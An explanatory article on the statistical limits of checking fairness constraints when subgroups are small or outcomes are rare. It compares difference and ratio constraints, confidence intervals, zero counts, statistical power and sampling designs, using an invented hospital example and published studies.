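# Fairness constraints on small subgroups and rare outcomes: statistical limits

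## What is a subgroup constraint, and how is it checked?

A subgroup constraint is a requirement that a predictive model behave similarly across groups of people, within a stated tolerance. It might apply to the share of each group that the model selects, the rate at which it makes a particular error, or how closely its predicted probabilities match what later happens. Researchers and companies check these constraints on models for hiring, education, criminal justice and medicine. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* notes that under TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, developers should address fairness while they build the model. The check is easy arithmetic when every group is large and the outcome is common. When a group is small or the outcome is rare, the rates are calculated from only a few cases, so the check can fail a fair model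 or pass an unfair one.

When an outcome is rare, a small subgroup may contain very few cases. In a study from UMass Memorial Health, a Massachusetts hospital system, Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) tested models that use health records to predict whether a patient will attempt suicide within 90 days of an outpatient visit (*Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*). Attempts followed 1,141 of 755,322 visits, or 0.15%. Black patients made 3,698 of the 112,545 visits in the primary-care test set, and only one of these patients had an attempt. Some of the models caught no attempts among Black patients, and the researchers called the models unfair. They may be right, but this result rests on one patient. At the test set's average rate, 3,698 visits would have produced only about five attempts.

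### The rates, and whom each one counts

In an invented example with rounder numbers, a hospital uses a model to screen patient records for a dangerous condition. The model gives each patient a risk score, and staff follow up everyone whose score passes a threshold. The hospital evaluates the model on 20,000 records. The base rate, meaning the share of people who have the condition, is 2%, so there are 400 positives. Among the groups in the data, a large one has 10,000 records and 200 positives, and a small one has 400 records and 8 positives. The true miss rate is 20% in both, meaning that over an unlimited number of new patients, the model would miss one positive in five in each group. The model is therefore fair with respect to missed patients, and any gap between the two groups' miss rates in the test data is due to chance.

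| Quantity | Definition | People behind it, large group | People behind it, small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of the group who have the condition | 10,000 | 400 |
| Selection rate | share of the group whom the model flags | 10,000 | 400 |
| Miss rate | share of positives whom the model fails to flag | 200 | 8 |
| False alarm rate | share of people without the condition whom the model flags | 9,800 | 392 |
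| Calibration | of the people who get a given predicted probability, whether that share have the condition | those with that score | those with that score |

The definitions are standard, but the names vary. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, calls the selection rate the "acceptance rate", the miss rate the "false negative rate" and the false alarm rate the "false positive rate". Medical papers usually report sensitivity, which is one minus the miss rate. Calibration by group needs the most data because it splits each group again by score. If the hospital sorted its small group into ten equal bands of predicted risk, each band would hold 40 people and, on average, 0.8 positives.

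Overall accuracy is of little use here. A model that flagged nobody would be right about 98% of the hospital's patients but would find none of the sick ones. For screening, the miss rate usually matters most. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) considered who reads a clinical score and what harm each kind of error does, and they gave priority to missed cases for both hospital readmission and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). They cite a drop in survival of about 7.6% for each hour of delay in effective treatment of septic shock. A needless alert leads to unneeded blood tests and antibiotics and takes up staff attention. They also point out that the miss rate is calculated only from positives, so the relevant sample size is the number of positives in the smaller group. For the hospital, that is 8 of the 400 people in that group.

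Comparing groups on one error rate can still mislead if nobody looks at the other. For sepsis, Roy and colleagues want the miss rate compared at a fixed alarm rate, since a model can always miss fewer people by flagging more. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports that in 60 of 117 chest X-ray models on one dataset, the racial group with the fewest false alarms also had the lowest sensitivity, against about 29 expected by chance. Judged only on false alarms, those models would have seemed to serve that group best. A likely reason is that a single threshold can fall at a different point on each group's range of scores. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a statistical toolbox for checking medical models, found such a case in a chest X-ray model. Its miss rate differed significantly between racial groups, but its ability to rank patients by risk did not.

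People also disagree about whether error rates should be equal. When base rates differ between groups, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates, as *Classification* explains, and forcing them to be equal can make predictions needlessly worse for some groups. *Classification* replies that unequal error rates still show who is harmed by the model's mistakes. The hospital example gives both groups the same base rate to keep the statistical question separate from this disagreement.

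### Differences and ratios

"Similar" needs a number, and there are two common ways to supply one. A difference constraint limits one group's rate minus another's. A ratio constraint limits one rate divided by the other. UMass' *AI Safety*, the introductory page of the Seldonian project (which builds learning algorithms that accept a user's own definition of unfair behaviour), has an example of each. With m₁ and m₂ for the miss rates of two groups, they are:

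- difference: |m₁ − m₂| ≤ 0.1
- ratio: max(m₁/m₂, m₂/m₁) < 1.1

The ratio constraint is much stricter than the difference constraint, although the two limits look alike. If one group's miss rate is 20%, the difference constraint allows rates from 10% to 30% in the other group, while the ratio constraint allows only rates between about 18.2% and 22%. Looser ratio limits are also common, such as the band from 0.8 to 1.25, which resembles the "four-fifths rule" of US employment law.

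The gap between the two forms widens as the rates fall. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, take a model with false alarm rates of 2% for Black people and 1% for white people. The difference is one percentage point, which passes almost any difference constraint, yet the model wrongly flags Black people twice as often. The algebra behind this is short. Define the relative gap as one minus the smaller rate divided by the larger. Then

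relative gap = |m₁ − m₂| / max(m₁, m₂)

Neither rate can exceed 1, so the relative gap is never smaller than the plain difference. If a model's relative gap is under 5%, the difference is under 5 percentage points too, but a model with a tiny difference can have almost any relative gap.

Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio unless there is an application-specific reason to prefer the difference. They also asked five sets of authors who had trained models with one of the two forms why they chose it, and all five had used the difference because earlier papers had. The recommendation is sound when the rates are known exactly, as the algebra assumes. With only eight positives, however, the question that matters is which form copes better with noisy data, and Yeh and colleagues leave that open.

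A constraint must also specify what each group's rate is compared with. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a general form that compares each group with the whole population: |m(G) − m(everyone)| < ε for every group G, where m is any performance measure and ε is the tolerance. Other checks compare the best group with the worst, which can change the result. *Performing a Fairness Assessment*, part of the guide to the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, uses a toy dataset of 18 people in three groups. Sensitivity differs by 0.2 between the best and worst groups, but no group is more than 0.1 away from the overall figure. With a tolerance of 0.15, the model would fail the best-to-worst comparison but pass the comparison with the whole population.

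The guide also recommends printing the number of people in each group, so that readers can spot rates that might be noise. But a miss rate is calculated only from the positives, so the group's size overstates the sample behind it. The smallest group in the toy data has four people but only two positives, and its sensitivity of 0.5 means that the model caught one of them.

### Sampling noise, standard errors and confidence intervals

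The hospital's test data are one sample of the patients it might have had. A different month would have brought different patients and a different measured miss rate, even with the same model. This variation is sampling noise. One more missed patient raises the measured miss rate by half a percentage point in the large group and by 12.5 points in the small group. The small group's measured rate can only be 0%, 12.5%, 25% and so on up to 100%, so it cannot equal the true value of 20%.

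The small group's measured miss rate varies widely by chance. If the group has eight positives and the true miss rate is 20%, the model misses none of them in about one sample in six. In about one sample in five it misses three or more, which gives a measured miss rate of at least 37.5%. Someone who saw only one of these samples might conclude that the model works perfectly for the group or works poorly for it.

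The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a rate p measured on n people, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). In the large group this is √(0.2 × 0.8/200), or about 2.8 points. In the small group n is 8, and the standard error is about 14.1 points. The small group has 1/25 as many positives but only five times the standard error, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Using all 400 members of the small group as n, instead of only the 8 positives, would give a standard error of 2 points, about a seventh of the correct value.

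A constraint compares two noisy rates, so the gap between them includes the noise of both. The standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 14.1²), about 14.4 points. Nearly all of it comes from the small group, so more data on the large group would barely reduce it. The difference constraint above has a tolerance of 10 points, which is less than one standard error.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The simplest kind, the Wald interval, is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors for 95% confidence. This means that if the hospital repeated the whole evaluation many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The interval covers only the uncertainty from testing on a limited sample of patients. If the records contain wrong diagnoses, or the test hospital is unlike the ones that will use the model,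 the true rate can be well outside the interval.

If the model misses 40 of the 200 positives in the large group, the Wald interval runs from 14.5% to 25.5%, which is informative. If it misses two of the eight in the small group, the same formula gives −5% to 55%, and a negative miss rate is impossible. When the model misses nobody, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval containing only 0%. Mostly for that reason, a nominal 95% Wald interval contains the true miss rate of 20% in only 82% of samples of eight. For such rates, Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox uses the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100% and remains wide when the count is zero. For two misses out of eight, it runs from 7% to 59%, and in the hospital's small group it would contain the true rate in about 94% of samples.

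How badly the simple formula fails depends on the quantity being estimated. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports simulations for a measure of how far two clinical models diverge within a subgroup. Wald intervals contained the true value 91.4% of the time with 10 people in the subgroup and 95.6% with 200. The shortfall with 10 people is milder than the hospital's. A better formula describes the uncertainty more accurately but does not remove it. An interval from 7% to 59% is compatible with a model that serves the small group very well and with one that misses most of its sick patients.

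### Auditing, training and certifying

People use subgroup constraints for different jobs, and noise does different damage in each.

An audit checks whether a finished model meets the constraint, usually by computing each group's rate on test data and comparing the gap between groups with the tolerance. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object that this ignores sampling error and treats a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. They propose a significance test, which measures how likely a gap at least as large as the observed one would be if the groups' true rates were equal. The test limits how often a fair model is wrongly flagged as unfair, but it can also miss a large disparity, as a recent hospital study illustrates.

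In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran an alert model silently for 90 days in a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia, where 99 emergencies such as cardiac arrests occurred. The model gave warning of 83% of the emergencies among white patients (95% interval 72% to 93%) and 57% among Black patients (33% to 81%). It therefore missed 17% among white patients and 43% among Black patients, a difference of 26 points and a ratio of about 2.5, far outside both of the Seldonian limits. The significance test gave a p-value of 0.07, just above the customary cut-off of 0.05, and the researchers judged the model fair. The data do not support that conclusion, but they do not establish that the model is unfair either. The 99 emergencies also came from only 62 patients, so there were fewer independent cases than the count suggests. Roy and colleagues list three explanations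 for an audit that finds no disparity, all of which produce the same printed result: there is no disparity, the analyst examined the wrong features, or the group was too small to show anything.

In training, the constraint helps to shape the model. One of the methods that Yeh and colleagues tried adds the gap to the quantity that the training procedure minimises:

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × gap between groups

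A larger λ puts more weight on closing the gap. Other tools set a hard limit. Fairlearn lets the user bound either the difference or the ratio, but not both in the same constraint. When a constraint is applied during training, the model changes in response to noise in the measured gap. If the hospital's model misses three of the eight positives in the small group's training data, training will push it to catch one or two of those patients, possibly at other patients' expense. This closes the gap in the training data, but the gap may not stay closed for the next eight positives.

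Certification instead puts the burden of proof on the developer, who may release the model only if the data show, with a stated level of confidence, that it meets the constraint. In Seldonian algorithms, for example, the user sets the highest acceptable probability of unfair behaviour, and an algorithm that cannot meet that limit returns No Solution Found instead of a model. The typical failure is that a perfectly fair model gets no certificate because there is too little data on the small group.

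Himmelreich and colleagues describe the two burdens of proof as an "optimist," who presumes the model fair until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist," who presumes it unfair. Both test whether performance in every group clears a minimum level, using the measured rate plus or minus 1.64 standard errors. Suppose the hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 70%, and its model's true sensitivity is 80%. In the small group, the optimist passes the model unless it misses five or more of the eight positives. The pessimist rejects it if it misses even one, and accepts a perfect score only because the simple standard error is then zero. They therefore disagree when the measured miss rate is anywhere from 12.5% to 50%. In the large group, which has 200 positives, they disagree only from 25% to 35.5%.

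## How do differences and ratios behave when counts are small?

Yeh and colleagues prefer ratios, but the hospital's small group has only eight positives, so a ratio constraint will usually reject a fair model. A difference constraint works better at a miss rate of 20%, but it accepts almost any model when rates are very low.

### How noisy each form is

Let p₁ and p₂ be the true rates in two groups, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people behind them. The variance of an estimate is the square of its standard error. The two groups contain different people, so chance affects them independently and their variances add:

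variance of the difference = p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂

For the hospital, the large group contributes 0.0008 to the variance and the small group 0.02. The square root of their sum is the earlier standard error of 14.4 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives an uncertainty of about 28 points either way in the measured difference. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula, but with n as the number of people in the whole group. For miss rates, it then divides each group's variance by its base rate. This gives the same answer, since 2% of 400 is 8.

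Ratios need a different scale. Chance can make a ratio four times too large or four times too small, and on the ordinary scale those errors look very unequal (4 is much further from 1 than 0.25 is). Taking logarithms makes them equal in size and turns the ratio into a difference, log p₁ − log p₂. A small error in p changes log p by about that error divided by p. The variance of log p is therefore p(1 − p)/n divided by p², or (1 − p)/(np), and

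variance of the log ratio ≈ (1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)

The product np is the expected number of events, here missed patients. When the rate is low, 1 − p is close to 1, so each term is roughly one divided by the number of events, and group size matters only through that number. A group with 160 positives and a 1% miss rate has 1.6 expected misses, the same as the hospital's small group. Its ratio is no more stable, even though it has 20 times as many positives.

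For the hospital, the two terms are 0.02 and 0.5, so the standard error of the log ratio is 0.72. Multiplying this by 1.96 and exponentiating gives a factor of about 4. A model that treats the groups identically could easily show a ratio of 3 or one third.

As the rate falls, the noise in the difference between two groups' rates shrinks, while the noise in their ratio grows. The table shows this for two groups with the same true rate, with each group's rate estimated from 200 people.

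| True rate | Expected events per group | Difference uncertain by | Ratio uncertain by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9.8 points | 1.2 |
| 20% | 40 | 7.8 points | 1.5 |
| 5% | 10 | 4.3 points | 2.3 |
| 1% | 2 | 2.0 points | 7.0 |

The formulas are rough in the last row because it has only two events, but the trend is real. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues found the same pattern in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026), when they calculated how much data a test needs to detect a gap. For a fixed difference of 10 percentage points, the required sample size falls from 319 when the error rates are 20% and 30% to 42 when they are 0% and 10%. For a fixed ratio of 2, it rises from 88 at 20% and 40% to 463 at 5% and 10%.

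### How often a fair model passes

Suppose the hospital treats the large group's miss rate as exactly 20%, so that all the noise comes from the small group. A ratio limit of 0.8 to 1.25 then allows a measured miss rate between 16% and 25%. With eight positives, the only count that meets this limit is two misses, which gives a rate of exactly 25%. A fair model produces two misses 29% of the time, so it fails the constraint about 71% of the time. A difference limit of 0.1 allows rates from 10% to 30%, which means one or two misses, and the fair model fails it about 37% of the time.

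The last column of the next table gives the chance that each constraint passes an unfair model, one that misses 40% of the small group's positives.

| Constraint | Misses out of 8 that pass | Fair model passes | Unfair model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio from 0.8 to 1.25 | 2 | 29% | 21% |
| Difference of at most 0.1 | 1 or 2 | 63% | 30% |
| Ratio below 1.1 | none | never | never |

The ratio constraint passes the fair model only slightly more often than the unfair one, so the hospital would learn very little from the result. The difference constraint distinguishes them better, though it still passes the unfair model three times in ten. Every model would fail the Seldonian project's example ratio limit of 1.1, because no count out of eight gives a rate between 18.2% and 22%.

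The ratio constraint performs poorly partly because its tolerance is tighter at low rates. At a rate of 20%, a ratio of 1.25 allows an increase of only 5 points. Both limits allow a 10-point increase at a rate of 40%, and above that the difference limit is stricter. More data also help the looser limit sooner. If the small group had 80 positives, the fair model would fail the difference constraint less than 2% of the time but would still fail the ratio constraint 27% of the time.

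Hiring data have the same problem. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, imagine a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, below the four-fifths limit. If the firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would still be 0.67, but men would be the disadvantaged group. A firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women has the same ratio, but the larger counts make it much better evidence.

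### Low rates

A difference constraint has the opposite fault when rates are low. With a tolerance of 5 points, a model that misses 1% of one group's positives may miss 6% of another's, which is six times as many. No amount of data repairs this, because the fault lies in the tolerance. (Calibration constraints with a fixed tolerance share it, and proportional multicalibration, which makes the tolerance relative, is one response.)

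Measuring disparity as a ratio instead of a difference can reverse a ranking of models. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues compared five face recognition models on published error rates. Among white people, one model failed on 23.3% of women and 13.8% of men, and another on 4.2% of women and 1.2% of men. Of the five models, the first had the largest difference between women and men but the smallest ratio, and the second had the reverse. Most people would rather use the second model, because its errors are much rarer for both sexes, but a ratio constraint would favour the first.

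A ratio can also improve while the overall level of the rates changes greatly. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, adjusted the decision thresholds of models so that they would flag each group equally often. Before the adjustment, a model that predicted default on US farm loans flagged about 2% of each type of business, and it flagged partnerships 0.65 times as often as corporations. That ratio is well under 0.8, although the largest gap between business types was only 0.9 points. After the adjustment, the model flagged between 16% and 19% of every type. The ratio improved to 1.04, but the largest gap grew to 3.1 points. Neither figure shows that the model now flags at least eight times as many businesses, when only 5% default. An auditor who publishes a ratio should therefore publish the two rates as well.

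Researchers have proposed ways to keep a ratio from becoming very large when its denominator is near zero. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) sets a minimum value, or floor, for the denominator. With a floor of 1%, error rates of 0.1% and 0.4% give a ratio of 0.4 instead of 4, so the constraint ignores the gap. This is sensible if someone can justify treating error rates below the floor as unimportant, which may be hard when the errors are missed cases of a dangerous condition. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a study of face verification, instead divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. This is steadier than dividing by the lowest rate, but if any group has no errors, the geometric mean is zero and the ratio is undefined.

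### Which outcome to count

The difference between two groups' rates is the same size whether the auditor counts misses or catches, but the ratio depends on which is counted. If the groups' miss rates are 20% and 25%, their sensitivities are 80% and 75%, and the gap is 5 points either way. IPMA-HR, an association for public-sector personnel managers, illustrates the problem with ratios using an employer that keeps 80% of its older workers and 90% of its younger ones. The ratio of the retention rates is 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule. The layoff rates are 20% and 10%, and the ratio of the lower to the higher is 0.5, which fails the rule by a wide margin.

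For US employers, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines the four-fifths rule as a ratio of selection rates, not rejection rates, which makes it lenient when most applicants are selected. Raghavan and Kim point out that an employer who selects 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants passes with a ratio of 0.81, although it rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often. An employer who selects 2% and 1.5% fails with a ratio of 0.75, even though the gap excludes only 5 of every 1,000 Black applicants, compared with 170 in the first case.

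If the hospital counted catches instead of misses, the uncertainty in the ratio would drop from a factor of 4 to a factor of 1.4, because the small group has 6.4 expected catches and only 1.6 expected misses. A limit of 0.8 to 1.25 on the ratio of sensitivities allows zero, one or two misses out of eight. It passes the fair model 80% of the time and the unfair model 32% of the time, which is better than either constraint on misses.

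The improvement depends on the miss rate being fairly high. If the model caught 98% of one group's positives and 80% of another's, the ratio of sensitivities would be 0.82 and would pass, even though the second group's miss rate would be ten times as high. When misses are rare, even large relative differences in miss rates barely change the ratio of sensitivities, so the auditor has to compare the misses directly, although that comparison is noisier.

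### Zero counts

In about one in six samples, the fair model misses none of the small group's eight positives. The ratio of miss rates is then zero, or infinite if the small group's rate is in the denominator. If neither group has a miss, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. The log-ratio formula also fails when either group has no misses, because it divides by the number of misses.

Software can avoid the division by testing whether 0.8 × m₁ ≤ m₂ ≤ 1.25 × m₁, where m₁ is the large group's miss rate and m₂ is the small group's. This test always gives a result, but if the small group has no misses and the large group has some, the model fails because m₂ is below the lower limit. A hospital that cares only about harm to the small group could drop that limit. The test would then no longer catch a model that misses a much larger share of positives in the large group than in the small one.

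Another common remedy adds pseudo-counts, which are small invented counts, to the data. Adding half a miss and half a catch to zero misses out of eight gives an estimated rate of 0.5/9, or 5.6%. Adding one of each gives 1/10, or 10%. The ratio to the large group's 20% rate is 0.28 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The auditor's choice of pseudo-count, which the data don't determine, nearly doubles the ratio.

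Ferrara and colleagues use pseudo-counts in a more defensible way. For small groups, they start from a flat prior, which means they treat every combination of rates as equally plausible before seeing any data. This in effect adds one to each count, but they report the range of plausible values as well as the adjusted rate. For zero misses out of eight, that range is 0.3% to 34%. They use this method whenever any of four counts (people with and without the outcome, inside and outside the group) is below 30, so even a group with 100 positives and 20 misses counts as small.

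Differences are always defined, but tiny groups distort them too. Narla tested models on data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. For one model, the largest gap in error rates between racial groups was 1.000, the maximum possible. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced it to 0.296. The error rate for a group of one can only be 0% or 100%, so when unfairness is measured as the gap between the best and worst groups, it will often depend on that one person's result.

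### Confidence intervals at 0% and 100%

The Wald interval collapses to a single point at 0% or 100% because it puts the measured rate into p(1 − p)/n. The Wilson interval asks instead which true rates are compatible with the data, and it uses each candidate rate to work out its own noise. It keeps every p for which

|measured rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For zero misses, this simplifies to p ≤ 1.96²/(n + 1.96²). The upper limit is 32% with 8 positives and 1.9% with 200, so zero misses is much weaker evidence of a low miss rate in the hospital's group with 8 positives. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval doesn't use the normal approximation. It contains every rate that gives at least a 2.5% probability to a count as high as the observed one or higher, and at least 2.5% to a count as low or lower.

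| Interval | No misses out of 8 | Two misses out of 8 | Share of samples in which it contains the true 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −5% to 55% | 82% |
| Wilson | 0% to 32% | 7% to 59% | 94% |
| Exact | 0% to 37% | 3% to 65% | 99% |

Statisticians agree on rejecting the Wald interval for small samples but differ mildly on what should replace it. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) recommend the Wilson interval or the Bayesian Jeffreys interval when n is small, and the Agresti–Coull interval, a close relative of Wilson's, when n is larger. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports simulations in which the Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of the nominal 95%, but fell to 89% in the worst case, with 11 people and a true rate of 95%.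 Agresti–Coull coverage never fell below 92.5%. The exact interval's coverage was almost always above 95%, but the interval was somewhat wider. Wilson is a reasonable default for an audit, while the exact interval suits a developer who must guarantee the stated confidence.

The collapse is more misleading when the auditor compares groups. If the small group has no misses and the large group has 40 out of 200, the small group's term disappears from the variance of the difference. The Wald interval is then −20 ± 5.5 points, which seems to show that the model favours the small group. But a fair model would produce no misses in the small group about one time in six. An interval that combines the two groups' Wilson limits runs from −26 to +13 points, which correctly includes the possibility of no difference.

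### Confidence intervals for the ratio

Toolkits often report the disparate impact ratio, which is the ratio of selection rates, as a single number. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018) derived its large-sample distribution in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* so that auditors could attach an interval. They used the delta method, which gave the variance of log p above, but applied it directly to the ratio. Their interval is symmetric around the measured ratio.

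In the German Credit data, the ratio of favourable outcomes by applicants' origin is 0.77, below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. The confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so Besse and colleagues conclude that the data do not show a violation. The data do not show compliance either, since they are also compatible with a ratio of 0.7. For the COMPAS scores, the ratio is 0.71 with an interval from 0.68 to 0.74, which lies entirely below 0.8.

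*A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) later checked the formula against the bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and recalculates the ratio each time. On a census dataset of about 48,000 people, the formula gave an interval of 0.349 to 0.384, and 1,000 bootstrap samples gave 0.349 to 0.385. This agreement is reassuring for groups of thousands but is no evidence about groups of eight, where both methods can fail. If the small group has no misses, every bootstrap sample drawn from it has none either, so the bootstrap interval collapses just as the Wald interval does.

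Symmetric intervals for ratios also work poorly in small groups. Suppose the model misses two of the small group's eight positives and 40 of the large group's 200, for a ratio of 1.25. The symmetric interval runs from −0.29 to 2.79, which includes impossible negative ratios. Calculating the interval on the log scale and converting back gives 0.36 to 4.3. The upper end is what matters for safety, and the symmetric interval understates it by a third. For a dataset like German Credit, the two intervals are almost identical, so an auditor loses nothing by always using the log scale, provided that neither count is zero.

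### Which form suits which rates

The right form depends on the rate of the harmful outcome and on the number of events in the smaller group.

- **Between about 20% and 80%:** use a difference. Its noise is bounded, it doesn't matter which outcome the auditor counts, and a tolerance of a few points means roughly what it seems to mean.
- **Below about 20%, with enough events:** use a ratio of the harmful outcome, with its interval calculated on the log scale. If the large group's noise is negligible, about 8 events in the small group pin the ratio down to within a factor of 2, and about 77 to within a factor of 1.25.
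- **Below about 20%, with fewer events:** neither form can show that the groups are treated alike. A difference can still expose a gross failure, and the auditor should report the raw counts with Wilson or exact intervals.
- **Above about 80%:** a ratio of the harmful outcome can never exceed 1.25, so use a difference, or a ratio of the people who escape the harm if there are enough of them.

The 20% threshold is a judgement. At that rate, a 10-point tolerance lets the harm rise by half, and a hospital that cannot accept this should tighten the tolerance or switch to a ratio at a higher rate. The hospital's own miss rate is 20%, which gives 1.6 expected misses in the small group. The difference is the better choice there, but a fair model still fails that test more than a third of the time.

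## How large must a group be before a disparity can be detected?

A significance test would reduce the hospital's false alarms, but in a small group it would also miss most real disparities. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a disparity of a given size when one exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, where the test wrongly reports a disparity in 5% of samples when the true rates are equal. By that standard, detecting a difference between miss rates of 20% and 25% requires about 1,090 positives in each group, and the hospital's small group has eight.

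### Power and the smallest detectable gap

A measured gap is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the measured gap below that line half the time. For the measured gap to clear the line in 80% of samples, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

smallest detectable gap ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error of the difference

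This is also known as the minimum detectable effect. It isn't a hard limit, since a gap 70% as large still has a 50% chance of detection. Solving for the number of positives in each group gives

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 20% and 25%, this is 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 positives in each group. At a base rate of 2%, the hospital would need about 54,500 people in each group to find that many, but its whole dataset has 20,000.

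The formula is too rough for eight positives, but the probabilities are easy to calculate directly. Suppose the large group's miss rate is known to be 20%. A model with the same miss rate in the small group would miss four or more of the eight positives in 5.6% of samples and five or more in 1%. A two-sided test that limits false alarms to 2.5% in each direction therefore requires five misses. The model's true miss rate in the small group must be about 70% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the disparity. If the true rate is 40%, twice the large group's, the test detects the disparity only 17% of the time.

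The Philadelphia alert study was also underpowered. Its published confidence intervals imply that the smallest gap it could detect with 80% power was roughly 37 points. It had about a 50% chance of detecting a true gap of 26 points, the size it measured.

### How the required number changes

The next table shows how many people a comparison needs if one group's miss rate is 20%.

| Other group's miss rate | Positives per group | People per group, base rate 10% | Base rate 2% | Base rate 0.15% |
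|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 6,500 | 65,000 | 325,000 | 4.3 million |
| 25% | 1,090 | 10,900 | 54,500 | 727,000 |
| 30% | 290 | 2,900 | 14,500 | 194,000 |
| 40% | 79 | 790 | 3,900 | 52,000 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample size. The last column uses the base rate from the UMass Memorial suicide study, which had 755,322 visits. Even split into two equal groups, those visits would be too few to detect a 5-point gap.

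These figures are for detecting any gap at all, whereas a subgroup constraint allows some. Singh and colleagues therefore subtract the tolerance from the gap:

total sample = 7.85 × [v₁/w + v₂/(1 − w)] / (gap − tolerance)²

Here w is the first group's share of the sample. For selection rates, v is p(1 − p), and for miss rates it is p(1 − p) divided by the group's base rate. If the true miss rates are 20% and 40%, 79 positives per group are enough to show that the rates differ, but it takes about 314 per group to show that they differ by more than 10 points.

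A developer who wants to show that the gap is inside the tolerance needs an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the gap is too large. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* proposes this for healthcare models, with the tolerance and the sample size fixed in advance. (Certification raises the same problem in a stricter form.)

The gap in the formula should be the smallest one that would matter in practice. Singh and colleagues instead used the gaps they had measured in an income prediction model, only to illustrate the formula. It gave 1,379 people for an 11-point gap in sensitivity and 846,671 for a 0.3-point gap in negative predictive value (the share of negative predictions that are correct). Few auditors would want to spend that much effort to detect a 0.3-point gap.

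### Unequal groups, stratified sampling and oversampling

In the hospital's data, the large group has 25 times as many positives as the small one. If the hospital collected more records at the same ratio, it would need 609 positives in the small group to detect the 5-point gap. The small group makes up 2% of the records, so the hospital would need about 1.5 million records in all.

Stratified sampling avoids most of this work by drawing a chosen number of people from each group separately. With equal numbers from the two groups, the hospital would need about 109,000 records. Singh and colleagues show that the total is smallest when each group's sample size is proportional to the square root of its v, a rule called Neyman allocation. For miss rates of 20% and 25% with equal base rates, the best split is almost even. If the second group's base rate were 0.5% instead of 2%, about two-thirds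 of the sample should come from it.

Neyman allocation assumes that members of both groups are equally easy to find. When the small group is scarce, the hospital should use everyone it has from that group and add more people from the large one. The number of positives needed from the small group falls from 1,090 with equal groups to 840 if the large group has twice as many, but it never falls below about 590, however large the other group gets. The large group currently has 200 positives, so the hospital could not reliably detect a gap under about 8 points even with unlimited data on the small group.

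Because the miss rate depends only on positives, an auditor can also oversample by outcome. The hospital could search several years of records for small-group patients with the diagnosis and run the model on them alone. It would need 1,090 records instead of 54,500. This works only if the diagnosed patients resemble all the patients who had the condition. If doctors overlooked some cases, the model may well miss them too, and the audit would not count them. The auditor would also have to reweight the sample before calculating selection rates or calibration.

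Developers sometimes oversample a small group by copying its records until it is as large as the others. This gives the group more weight in training but adds no evidence to an audit. If the hospital copied each of its eight positives 100 times, the formula would give a standard error of 1.4 points instead of 14, although the data would still describe only eight patients.

### A test that adapts to group size

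Ferrara and colleagues designed a test that uses different statistics for large and small groups. In its basic form, it compares the selection rate in a group with the rate among everyone else:

1. Count the people selected and not selected, inside and outside the group. This gives four cells.
2. If every cell has at least 30 people, use a Wald test. Divide the difference in rates by its standard error, and report a violation if the result is more than 1.96 in either direction.
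3. If any cell has fewer than 30, use a Dirichlet-multinomial model. A Dirichlet distribution assigns probabilities to sets of shares that add up to one. The test starts from the flat prior described earlier and adds the observed counts. It then draws many sets of shares from the updated distribution, calculates the difference in rates for each, and takes the middle 95% of the differences. If that range excludes zero, the test reports a violation.

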